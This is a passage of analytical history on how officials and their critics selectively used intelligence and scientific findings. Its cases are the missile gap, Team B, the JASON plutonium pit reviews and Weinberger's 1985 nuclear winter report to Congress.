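Much higher numbers circulated outside the government. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop forecast that in 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 long-range missiles to America's 70. Senator John F. Kennedy drew on Alsop's work in a Senate speech that August. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, told the head of the CIA that the agency's figures were too low. Some of his information came from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile.

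In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, gave Congress lower forecasts, explaining that the earlier ones had described what the Soviet Union could build and the new ones what it probably would. Symington accused the administration of juggling the intelligence to balance the budget. His suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower wanted to hold down military spending and a low forecast suited him.

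The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. As coverage improved, analysts did not find the Soviet missile bases they had expected. In June 1961 the joint estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. In September it was 10 to 25 (NIE 11-8/1-61), but Air Force intelligence still put the number at about 50. The true number was about four, apart from launch pads at the test range. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Air Force analysts had suggested that medieval towers and a Crimean War memorial might be missile sites in disguise.

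The Air Force's interest in a large missile force may help to explain why its forecast was the highest, but not why nearly everyone was wrong. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was more than thirty times too high. The Army and Navy came closest, with a figure about twelve times too high. With so few photographs, an analyst could reasonably suppose that a country able to build missiles quickly was doing so. The Air Force's position in September 1961 is harder to defend, because by then the photographs should have led everyone to lower their estimates.

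The United States expanded its missile plans even as the estimated missile gap shrank. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to expand the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The force eventually reached 41 submarines and 1,000 Minutemen. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes this largely to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. Kennedy also had a strategic reason, since submarines and buried missiles could survive a surprise attack whether or not the enemy had more missiles. The high forecasts had helped justify the build-up, and when they collapsed the government relied on other arguments.

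### A decade of forecasts that were too low

The missile gap is the best-known American overestimate of Soviet forces, but Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had long warned that American forces were vulnerable, found that later forecasts were usually too low. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress from 1962 onwards for Soviet long-range missiles, submarine missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In 42 of 51 forecasts, even the top of the range was below the real number. The middle of the range was too high only twice.

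Officials do not always exaggerate threats. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviet leaders were not trying to match the United States in missile numbers, but by about 1970 they had more land-based long-range missiles than the Americans.

Wohlstetter's test also depended on his choices. He started in 1962, which left out the missile gap, and he counted only launchers and bombers, which left out other forecasts that proved too high. For instance, American officials in the 1960s feared that the Soviet Union would build missile defences across the country, but it deployed only 64 interceptors, all of them near Moscow. Low forecasts also don't show that officials had no preferences. McNamara was resisting Air Force requests for more missiles, so modest forecasts of Soviet strength helped him. The forecasts may also have been an honest overcorrection by agencies that had just been embarrassed.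 Wohlstetter's count does rule out a constant bias towards alarm, and anyone who blames the missile gap on such a bias has to explain why it disappeared for the rest of the decade.

### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles strengthened critics who thought the CIA had become complacent. Some of these critics sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who wanted independent experts to produce a rival to the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. William Colby, the CIA director, turned the idea down in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, approved it in 1976. The government's analysts became Team A, and three outside panels, together called Team B, received the same secret intelligence. One panel studied Soviet air defences and another studied missile accuracy. The third, which studied what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for, caused nearly all the controversy.

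Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, chaired it. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Pipes and his colleagues acknowledged in their report that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official one. No corresponding panel argued that the official view was too gloomy. A Senate intelligence subcommittee objected to this in 1978.

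Such a panel can still be useful as open advocacy, because it may find mistakes that an agency has stopped looking for. Pipes's panel reasonably complained that the CIA counted Soviet weapons carefully but tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Soviet military writers did take seriously the possibility of fighting such a war. But the panel went further and concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

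The panel's more specific claims were often inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Anne Cahn's *Team B* (1993) gives the actual number as 235. The panel also looked for Soviet devices that could detect submarines without using sound, and found no evidence that any were in service. It thought this hard to understand because the Soviet Union had spent heavily on the research, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some without the Americans noticing.

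That is a serious mistake in the odds arithmetic. Finding such a device would have raised the odds that the Soviet Union had one, so a competent search that finds nothing must lower them. Suppose the panel began at even odds and the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding a device that existed, with no false alarms. A failed search would lower the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29 per cent. The panel could have argued that the search was too weak to reveal much, which would have kept the probability near 50 per cent, but the failed search could not have raised it.

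Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (2003) that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the danger. Pipes continued to defend the exercise, and pointed out that the official estimate for 1976 had itself become more pessimistic. But the official estimates were not a reliable yardstick. A CIA review in 1989 found that they had overstated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation throughout 1974 to 1986, so analysts without Team B's selection rule had made a milder version of the same error.

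### Telling threat inflation from a warning

Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann's earlier study of the case for invading Iraq, *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), proposed four signs of it. Officials may make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible. They may choose the worst case on several largely unrelated questions. They may hold reassuring intelligence to a stricter standard than alarming intelligence. They may also argue in a circle, using an enemy's supposed weapons to prove hostile intentions and those intentions to prove the weapons.

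Kaufmann's third sign is the unequal standard seen in the four reports. In 2002 the US government treated aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy as evidence of a nuclear programme, although centrifuge specialists in its own Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Team B's argument about submarines comes close to the fourth sign, since the panel relied on its view of Soviet ambitions where it had no evidence.

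In a 2014 chapter for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, Benjamin Friedman stresses that people can inflate a threat without lying. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, citing deaths in the Canadian Rockies, says nothing false but leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

Friedman attributes the habit to incentives. A large weapons programme greatly benefits a military service and its contractors but costs each of millions of taxpayers little, so few of them have reason to study the subject. Information about foreign missiles is also expensive to collect, so most of it comes from the government or from analysts close to it (claims about Chinese AI raise the same difficulty). Friedman thinks nations misjudge threats mainly because they are deliberately misled. In his view, scholars blame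 honest misperception too readily, partly because it lets them recommend better analysis without challenging anyone's interests.

Friedman's account of incentives convincingly explains why exaggeration is rewarded, but it does not establish how often officials knowingly exaggerate. He acknowledges that exaggeration can be difficult to distinguish from a prudent warning. His theory also allows for underestimates, since he expects governments to do little when a response would burden a few groups heavily and help many people only slightly. That makes it more realistic than a rule that officials always exaggerate, but anyone applying it has to identify the interests involved before knowing how the threat turned out, because otherwise the theory could explain any result.

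Officials who have underestimated a threat before may also raise their later estimates in good faith. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much further advanced than American intelligence had believed. Analysts who remembered this in 2002 had an honest reason to doubt reassuring evidence. That history would justify a somewhat higher starting probability, but not dismissing the centrifuge specialists, whose evidence concerned the dimensions and material of particular tubes.

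### How long warhead cores last

Both sides of the argument over replacing plutonium pits, the cores of the first stage of American nuclear warheads, cite the same scientists but leave out different parts of their advice. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages it, so pits might eventually fail. The United States made pits in quantity at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, has planned since 2018 to make 80 new pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

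In 2006 the JASON scientists reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on ageing. The laboratories had studied old underground nuclear tests with pits of various ages, added a fast-decaying form of plutonium to samples to age them more quickly, and run computer simulations. They measured a warhead's health by two quantities. The margin M is the amount by which its first stage is expected to exceed the explosive power it needs, and U is the uncertainty in that figure. A pit reaches the end of its life when M has fallen to U. If scientists understand the ageing well, the lifetime is

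T = (M₀ − U₀) / S,

where M₀ and U₀ are the starting values and S is the margin lost each year. With invented values of 10, 4 and 0.05, a pit would last 120 years. If the starting uncertainty were 7, it would last only 60, although the plutonium aged at exactly the same rate. JASON warned that for warheads with small margins, different ways of handling error give different lifetimes.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of the review, reported that "most primary types have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". For the others, the laboratories had proposed or begun remedies. The scientists also asked for more work. For example, tests had shown that plutonium gets stronger with age under ordinary conditions, but had not shown whether it does so under the violent conditions inside an exploding warhead.

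NNSA's press release, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), gave JASON's figure with its qualification, along with the laboratories' more cautious minimum of 85 years for the majority of pits in most weapons. The agency's head, Linton Brooks, added that other factors controlled how long a weapon lasted. NNSA announced JASON's finding even though it weakened part of the agency's case for a new design it wanted at the time, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. An American Physical Society newsletter observed that the finding put the need for that warhead in doubt. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico was less careful that day. Its headline, *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006), dropped the word "most", though the first paragraph quoted JASON's sentence in full.

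JASON looked at the subject again in 2019, in a short letter that NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress the following April. The scientists wrote that current assessments did not "indicate any impending issues for the stockpile", but that the computer models might not be valid for old pits and the laboratories had given too little priority to research on ageing over the past decade. They urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", alongside the research. Even if all went well, rebuilding the factories and skills would take so long that some pits would be eighty years old before anyone could replace them.

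The two halves are consistent, but each is misleading alone. A householder with a sound roof can still be wise to find a roofer if roofers take twenty years to train.

NNSA's *SRS Pit Production EIS* (2020), its environmental study of the Savannah River plant, is a clear case of selective quotation. Members of the public had objected that existing pits would last much longer than the agency claimed, and had asked about JASON's letter. The agency quoted the letter's sentence urging production and left out the one reporting no impending issues. It also wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence to rule out concerns of pit aging". The omitted sentence was directly relevant to the public's objection about how long pits last.

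The agency's demand for conclusive evidence is easier to defend. It argued that if it waited and then discovered a problem, the country would be in a very difficult position. Someone who fears that outcome more than the cost of an unnecessary factory can reasonably build before the danger is proven, as MacCoun's standard of proof allows. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, was more candid in 2021, when he said that scientists could prove neither that the old pits would fail nor that they would work, and that the answer was to make new ones immediately. NNSA also had reasons to build that were unrelated to ageing, including a legal requirement for 80 pits a year, new safety features and growing threats from rival powers. The selective quotation may therefore have made little difference to the decision.

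Better research could have narrowed the dispute much earlier. According to the Government Accountability Office's summary *Nuclear Weapons* (2024), independent reviewers had found before 2021 that NNSA was not giving research on ageing enough priority. NNSA then began a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion. There is no evidence that it had neglected the research to avoid the findings, but the neglect left it free to cite uncertainty as a reason to build.

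JASON finished its latest review in March 2026. The public summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), again contains both reassurance and caution. The plutonium "appears to be aging slowly", and the observed changes do not cast doubt on how the weapons perform at present. However, some effects of ageing had begun to appear in experiments after 2010, and JASON expected updated assessments by the 2030 fiscal year. It advised the agency to give priority to underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and to establishing "pit production capabilities that may be needed" if ageing causes trouble later, but the summary no longer includes the 2019 phrase about speed.

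NNSA handled this summary very differently from the one in 2006. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reported on 15 July that the agency had sent campaigners who requested the summary a copy with all the text blacked out. Public comment on a new environmental study of pit production closed the next day, and the agency released the text on 7 August. The summary was unclassified, but a notice restricting it to NNSA and its contractors gave officials a formal reason to withhold it. They released it within weeks anyway, which suggests that the reason was not a strong one. Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026) noted that the full report remained secret.

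### Opponents can be selective too

Several critics of the pit programme quoted JASON as selectively as the agency had, though they had good reason to complain about the blacked-out pages. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Dylan Spaulding said the scientists had found that ageing "doesn't pose a risk" to the existing stockpile. JASON's finding covered only present performance, and Spaulding's statement did not mention its advice on production. In October, Spaulding and Curtis Asplund described the finding accurately in an article (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026), but the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* advertised it in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* as being about "a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist".

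Critics also understated the urgency of the 2019 advice. A letter to the energy secretary from the Office of Senator Warren (2025) reported that JASON had recommended "some level of new pit production", whereas the advice said "as expeditiously as possible". An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), claimed that the 2006 review had confirmed that pits in general last at least 100 years.

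Other opponents gave both halves but concluded more than they supported. SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) quoted the passage on production and fairly pointed out that JASON no longer asked for speed, but then concluded that no new production was needed, which JASON had not found. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) also quoted both parts, but inferred that little if anything had changed since 2006, although the summary describes effects that scientists first observed after 2010.

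The Union of Concerned Scientists in particular seems to have judged the two documents by different standards. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), Stephen Young of the Union dismissed the 2019 letter because it "provides no data at all on anything" to support its call for production. The criticism was fair, since the public letter was a brief overview of classified work. But the two-page 2026 summary contains no measurements or lifetimes either, and the Union cited it as casting doubt on the agency's case. Young and Spaulding are different people, and the Union may have had other reasons to trust the later study, though its published statements do not give any.

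The agency's selectivity probably matters more, because NNSA can withhold a document and spend billions of dollars based on its own reading of it, while its critics can only try to persuade. Neither side can work out how large the programme should be from JASON's public advice, because the 2019 letter and the 2026 summary support having some ability to make pits but give no number. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, explained the figure of 80 a year as 4,000 pits divided by 50 years, and objected that the country had fewer than 2,000 deployed. Replacing 2,000 over the same period would take 40 a year. Officials can't choose between 40 and 80 from studies of plutonium alone, because the choice depends on how many warheads the country should keep.

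## Accepting a warning and using it to support existing plans

NNSA and its critics each quoted the part of JASON's advice that helped them. A sponsor can also accept all of an unwelcome finding and argue that it makes an existing plan more necessary. This argument may be sound. If the navy's hypothetical depot is more likely to burn than anyone thought, a hardened building becomes more valuable. But so do a smaller fuel store and the second site up the coast, and a fair use of the finding would compare all three options by the same standard.

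After scientists warned of nuclear winter, the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, reported to Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). He said that the danger made his weapons programmes more urgent, but that scientists understood it too poorly for him to adopt new measures against it.

### How a nuclear war could cool the earth

When a nuclear weapon explodes over a city, its heat sets some fires directly, and its blast starts others by breaking gas pipes, short-circuiting wires and rupturing fuel tanks. Burning oil, asphalt and plastic produce the blackest smoke. Hot air above the fires carries the smoke upwards, and rain soon washes out most of what stays low. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up, has hardly any rain, so smoke there can remain for months or years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which may lift them further. Over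 one to several weeks, winds would spread the smoke across a region thousands of kilometres wide. The surface beneath would receive less sunlight and cool, faster on land than at sea. Explosions at ground level would also throw up fine dust, which scatters more sunlight than it absorbs.

Studies of nuclear war had largely overlooked smoke from fires until 1982. The Swedish journal *Ambio* had asked the chemist Paul Crutzen for an article on damage to the ozone layer, and he and John Birks expanded it to cover fires. They guessed that a million square kilometres of forest might burn. Later estimates were much lower, but the article led other scientists to also study smoke from burning cities.

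In December 1983, *Science* published a study by Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan that traced the effects of nuclear war from the explosions to the resulting temperatures. It became known as TTAPS, after their initials, and Turco coined the term "nuclear winter". Their main case was a war with 10,400 weapons and a total yield of 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it used on cities and industry. CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment prepared jointly by several American intelligence agencies, summarised the study's results, in which smoke cut sunlight in northern mid-latitudes by more than 95 per cent for over a week and land temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

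The five scientists also modelled smaller wars. A 3,000-megaton attack that avoided cities had less effect on the climate, but a 100-megaton attack using 1,000 small weapons on about 100 cities still caused severe cooling. Sagan suggested that there might be a threshold, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, beyond which a nuclear war would ruin even an attacker that faced no retaliation. However, the 100-megaton case is a poor guide to where such a threshold lies, because its assumptions about smoke differed from those in the main case.

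A simple formula shows why those assumptions matter so much. The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke is

I/I₀ = e^(−τ), with τ = kM/A,

where M is the mass of smoke, A is the area it covers and k is the area of light that each gram blocks. The main case had 225 million tons of smoke. Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, that is about 0.9 grams above every square metre. If each gram blocks 4 square metres of light (a round value chosen for illustration), τ is about 3.5 and only 3 per cent of the direct sunlight arrives. With a tenth of the smoke, τ is 0.35 and 70 per cent arrives. The intelligence agencies thought that the amount of smoke could indeed vary by a factor of ten or more. Doubling the smoke, by contrast, would make little practical difference, because the sky would already be almost dark.

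The climate model was also crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it had no coasts or seasons and could not account for the oceans warming the land. It spread the smoke over the whole hemisphere at the start, which made temperatures fall too fast. The TTAPS scientists acknowledged that including the oceans would reduce the cooling. Later models that included them gave drops of around 10°C, compared with up to 30°C in TTAPS. The intelligence agencies added that even if the early work was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling could still damage crops in some areas.

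Scientists at Livermore, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, had meanwhile done their own internal study in August 1983. National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes the study, which assumed some 6,300 warheads and found average land cooling of 5 to 10°C in the northern hemisphere and up to 30°C in the middle of continents. The Livermore team stressed that it had assumed smoke would leave a disturbed atmosphere at the normal rate, which was clearly wrong, but it could not calculate a better one. It still judged its results to be in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS.

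The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences, published in December 1984. The Academy's committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the land in the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the quantities involved lay near the mild end of its range or scientists had overlooked something that would soften the effect. The committee did not forecast a nuclear winter or give a probability. It listed what it did not know, including how much smoke large fires make, how high the smoke rises, how much of it rain removes in the first days and whether any model could follow it afterwards. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reviewed the subject in *Nuclear Winter* (1986) and reported that the committee would not vouch for any particular figure but wanted every analysis of the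 consequences of nuclear war to include the possibility of severe effects.

### What Weinberger told Congress

In 1984 Congress passed a law requiring the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to review the science of nuclear winter and evaluate what it implied for strategy, targeting, weapons purchases, arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how he would build the results into policy. Weinberger submitted a 17-page report in March 1985, and about half of it covered the science.

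His account of the fires, smoke and cooling was much like that of the scientists who had raised the alarm, and he accepted that events might unfold roughly as they had described after a major attack. He wrote that even the milder climatic effects might threaten human survival on a scale similar to the other horrors of nuclear war. He also told Congress about early results that made the danger look worse, such as the finding that sunlight could lift smoke and keep it in the air longer.

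His doubts were about the numbers, since nobody could say how far temperatures would fall, for how long or where. He said it was "beyond our ability to predict, even in gross terms" whether the climatic effects would matter as much as the immediate destruction. He quoted a panel of the Defense Science Board, a group that advises the Pentagon, which thought that current knowledge could not rule out either a war with no long-term climatic effects or one followed by months of frost.

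The most striking figures in Weinberger's critique came from research his department had paid for. R. D. Small and B. W. Bush had estimated the smoke from fires outside cities at 3,500 hypothetical targets, allowing for the vegetation and weather at each. TTAPS had assumed more than 30 times as much smoke from such fires as they found for July, and almost 300 times as much as they found for January. Weinberger presented the gap as an example of how uncertain the inputs were and said that work was under way to explain it. But the comparison did not cover cities, and the intelligence agencies considered smoke from burning cities the key variable.

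Weinberger's conclusions about policy differed from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Weinberger's conclusion | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Modernising nuclear weapons | More urgent | It strengthens deterrence, and newer weapons do less unwanted damage |
| Missile defence | May reduce climatic effects more than any cuts the Soviet Union would soon accept | It would destroy warheads before they exploded |
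| Negotiated arms cuts | Worth pursuing, but cuts achievable soon would not greatly reduce the consequences of a large war | Large forces would remain |
| A freeze on new weapons | Harmful | It would stop the move to smaller, more accurate weapons |
| Exploding weapons closer to the ground to limit fires | Wait for better information | It might cause worse fallout |
| Civil defence | No change for now | Planners could not design cost-effective measures without better science |

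Weinberger ended a passage on modernisation by writing that the possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency to the implementation of these programs". Just before that, he had mentioned plans to make short-range nuclear weapons more accurate and less powerful, and to replace some of them with conventional ones. Those changes could plausibly mean fewer fires. But the passage also covers new missiles, bombers and submarines, whose link to smoke is much weaker and depends mainly on the claim that a stronger force makes war less likely. Some AI developers make a similar argument when they cite the dangers of AI as a reason to build it sooner.

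He wrote that his policies reduced the likelihood of severe climatic effects, but acknowledged that the government had adopted them before anyone was studying such effects. In the preface he added that earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear war had all led to the conclusion that the basic policy would remain sound even if the effect were very widespread and very severe. This is close to what Boswell calls pure substantiating use. If no finding would change the basic policy, the research cannot inform it, but can still be used to support it. He did allow for instrumental use in the details, because he expected better science to help planners choose targets and design weapons that start fewer fires.

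### The case for the department

Using an assessment to support existing plans is not necessarily selective, and Weinberger had strong arguments. The weaknesses he found in TTAPS were real. The Academy's committee had named most of them, the TTAPS scientists had admitted several, and GAO later found that experts broadly agreed that significant uncertainties remained. Weinberger also said he did not mean his list of deficiencies as a criticism, because a simple model is a reasonable place to start.

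The department had paid for the Academy study that produced the "clear possibility" finding, and its own spending on the question rose from $400,000 in the 1983 fiscal year to a planned $2.5 million in 1986.

The trend towards smaller weapons was also real. Weinberger reported that over about twenty years the number of American nuclear weapons had fallen by some 30 per cent and their total explosive power by nearly a factor of four. A weapon that can hit a missile silo precisely needs less power and should burn less of the surrounding area. Stopping all new weapons would have kept older and larger ones, such as the Titan missile, in service for longer.

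Weinberger's most important argument concerned deterrence. The expected damage from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the harm it would do. In an invented example, one-sided cuts that halved the harm but raised the yearly chance of war from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would increase the expected damage by half. Someone who believed American weakness would tempt the Soviet Union could therefore take nuclear winter seriously and still oppose such cuts. He also denied that fear of the climate effects would deter Soviet leaders by itself, since he could not be sure they expected a nuclear winter to follow every attack they might consider.

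His argument was weaker when he said that analysts who assumed attacks on cities had misunderstood American policy, which did not target population. GAO's auditors pointed out that the department had not said how many of its military and industrial targets lay in or near cities, or what it believed the Soviet Union would hit. Aiming only at a factory would not keep the city around it from burning. An official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs also told the auditors that target planners still considered only blast, so the department was not yet estimating the fires its own plan would start.

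### Whether missile defence met the same standard

In March 1983 President Reagan had called for research into defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Weinberger thought that it might deal with the climatic danger too. "Even a single-layer defense", he wrote, might reduce the atmospheric effects more than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept in the near term. (A layer is one chance to hit a missile or its warheads at a particular stage of flight, and planners hoped to have several.)

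He could make this comparison without knowing how bad a nuclear winter would be. Suppose the climatic effect has probability p and would do harm L, and that a measure removes a fraction r of the harm. The benefit of the measure is then

p × L × r.

Two measures share the same p and L, so their ranking depends only on r. An official who is quite unsure about the climate can still say which would prevent more smoke.

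But that requires some estimate of r, and Weinberger gave none for missile defence. His own figures imply a demanding standard. He wrote that the United States had proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, so each side had roughly 7,500. The cut would remove 2,500 warheads on each side, preventing 5,000 explosions if both sides fired everything. An American defence stops only Soviet warheads, so to prevent as many explosions it would have to destroy 5,000 out of 7,500, or two in three. If the Soviet Union would accept a cut of only a tenth, the defence would need to stop one in five. These calculations assume that every warhead makes the same amount of smoke and that the Soviet Union builds no more of them. Weinberger's claim might have been right, but he did not estimate how well the defence would work or how large a cut the Soviet Union would accept,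 and the claim depended on both.

He also made an uneven comparison between the arms cuts the two governments could agree on soon and what missile defence might do once built. In 1985 missile defence was a research programme, and the United States had no working defence against long-range missiles. A fair comparison would have set near-term cuts against near-term defences, or a future defence against the cuts that might be possible by the same date. The Air Force's choice of 2075 as the end date for its missile study raised a similar problem.

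Three months earlier, American intelligence analysts had considered whether Soviet missile defences could prevent a nuclear winter. To do this as well as protect its forces, they wrote, Moscow would need "a much more extensive defense capability", one that let fewer warheads through and also covered cities. Weinberger did not mention this difficulty. A defence that guards missile silos may be useful even if some warheads get through, but it does not stop a warhead aimed at an oil refinery.

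Critics also warned that the Soviet Union would respond to a defence by building more missiles, which could cancel the benefit. Weinberger answered that the Soviet Union had quadrupled its weapons since 1972, when a treaty left the United States undefended, so American vulnerability had not restrained it. That is a fair point about the treaty, but it does not show how the Soviet Union would respond to a defence. Weinberger had criticised the climate models in detail over several pages, but he relied on one historical example to predict that defences would make arms cuts more likely.

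The symmetry check shows that Weinberger did not hold the climate models and missile defence to the same standard. He treated the lack of reliable numbers as a reason to postpone changes in civil defence and in the height at which weapons explode, but he still made a comparison that favoured missile defence. A consistent rule of changing nothing until more is known could explain part of this pattern, since it would keep existing programmes running and new ones waiting, whatever they were. That rule would allow him to continue missile defence research, but not to claim that nuclear winter strengthened the case for it, because nuclear winter should have had no bearing on missile defence either way until the science improved.

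He wrote "may" rather than "will", and the passage is brief, so it probably had little effect on whether the programme went ahead. Not all of the programme's supporters saw nuclear winter as a useful argument. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and a leading promoter of missile defence, was surprised by the TTAPS findings. According to the National Security Archive, he looked for ways to refute or weaken them, and laboratory staff helped him with a critical article in *Nature*. But he conceded in print that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter.

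### Other conclusions from the same science

Congress was not satisfied with the 17-page report and ordered the department to submit another by March 1986. It also urged the president to propose a joint study with the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, GAO interviewed scientists, officials and policy analysts and found that they did not agree on what to do.

Some analysts wanted very large cuts, to bring both arsenals below the point at which a war could cause a nuclear winter. Others replied that neither side could verify such cuts, that smaller arsenals might make war look safer, and that other countries might then try to catch up. Some people also feared a new arms race in weapons that could burrow into the ground and start fewer fires. Weinberger had listed these weapons as a promising development. Another proposal was that the two powers agree not to target cities, although neither could have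 checked the other's targets. Analysts also suggested better crisis communications between the two governments, which would be useful whether or not nuclear winter was real.

Weinberger's conclusions were consistent with the science, but so were others within this range. The Royal Society of Canada also acknowledged the uncertainties, but advised its government to consider the military and social consequences at once. An abstract of RAND's *Nuclear winter*, on American and Soviet strategy, warned that the political atmosphere "may obstruct sober consideration" of the subject.

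The Pentagon paid for some of the work on the wider implications of nuclear winter. GAO found that the Defense Nuclear Agency and an Air Force research centre had each produced a preliminary study of the policy implications, but the department did not regard either as definitive or as a basis for action. The Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* described an unofficial study for the department, whose concerns included civil defence, strategy and the choice of targets. A spokesman for the civil defence agency admitted to the paper that the agency had "not gone into the long-range implications".

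Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Winter* reached practical conclusions without settling how cold it would get. The main threat was to food. The United States and the Soviet Union each held at least a year's reserve but would struggle to distribute it after a war, and countries without reserves could face shortages even if they took no part. This was specific enough for a government to begin civil defence planning for the loss of one harvest. The civil defence agency's decision to wait may have reflected a shortage of money or interest as much as a shortage of evidence.

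The White House science office took an even stricter line than Weinberger. When GAO sent it a draft, the office complained that even discussing policy implications gave the theory more validity than it deserved, and that the basic science had to come first. GAO kept the discussion, saying that it recommended no particular policy. If the White House office was right, Weinberger should not have drawn policy conclusions the year before. The contrast shows that the administration had no single rule about what an uncertain theory could support, but it does not prove a double standard, because Weinberger worked in a different part of the government and Congress had required him to address policy.

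Better research was the obvious way to reduce the uncertainty, and the government did increase spending on it, from $3.5 million across all agencies in the 1985 fiscal year to $5.5 million in 1986. The committee that drafted the research plan had also offered larger budgets of $7.5 million and $14 million, and some scientists told GAO that the approved amount could not pay for experiments on large fires. An official of the Defense Nuclear Agency replied that such experiments were planned. As with plutonium ageing, an agency that cites uncertainty as its reason to wait has a particular duty to reduce it, but a modest budget is weak evidence that anyone wanted the uncertainty to last.

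The scientists faced accusations of selective use too. *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the prediction of a climatic catastrophe as "political misuse of science". Sagan had certainly taken a side. He set out the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs* the same winter TTAPS appeared, and the threshold he gave was more precise than the model could support. But the Livermore team and the Academy's committee, neither of which was campaigning for disarmament, had found the basic mechanism plausible.

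### Soviet use of the findings

The Soviet government used the same science against American weapons. In August 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy's Computer Center, presented a study at a conference in Italy. Many people took it as independent confirmation of nuclear winter, but the CIA assessment explained why it was not. Aleksandrov had brought the climate model back from the United States and simplified it for a much slower Soviet computer, on which one run took 40 hours. The two scientists' assumptions were equivalent to about 700 million tons of smoke, against 100 to 300 million in TTAPS. They also treated dust as smoke and assumed that the mixture absorbed all the sunlight. They found that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40°C.

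Aleksandrov went further in public, saying that a nuclear war of any size, even 100 megatons, would end the human race or reduce it to a condition worse than prehistoric. According to the assessment, Soviet scientists admitted errors in private but kept repeating the results in public. The Soviet climatologist Kirill Kondrat'yev thought that Aleksandrov and like-minded colleagues had gone far beyond what their limited work justified.

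American intelligence agencies were not neutral judges of Soviet science. They acknowledged in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet work original and useful. Adding a third dimension to the model, and later allowing the smoke to move, were modest advances. GAO's auditors agreed that the Soviet contribution had been small, but saw no basis for a firm conclusion about what Soviet leaders really believed.

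Soviet officials also applied the nuclear winter finding only to the United States, arguing that its arsenal was too large and its new weapons unnecessary while they continued to oppose deep cuts in their own heaviest missiles. The intelligence agencies expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy, partly because the evidence was not yet convincing and partly because Soviet leaders saw no response to it in American programmes. The agencies predicted that if nuclear winter ever threatened Soviet military doctrine, officials in Moscow would probably demand exceptionally high standards of proof, "standards that probably cannot be met".

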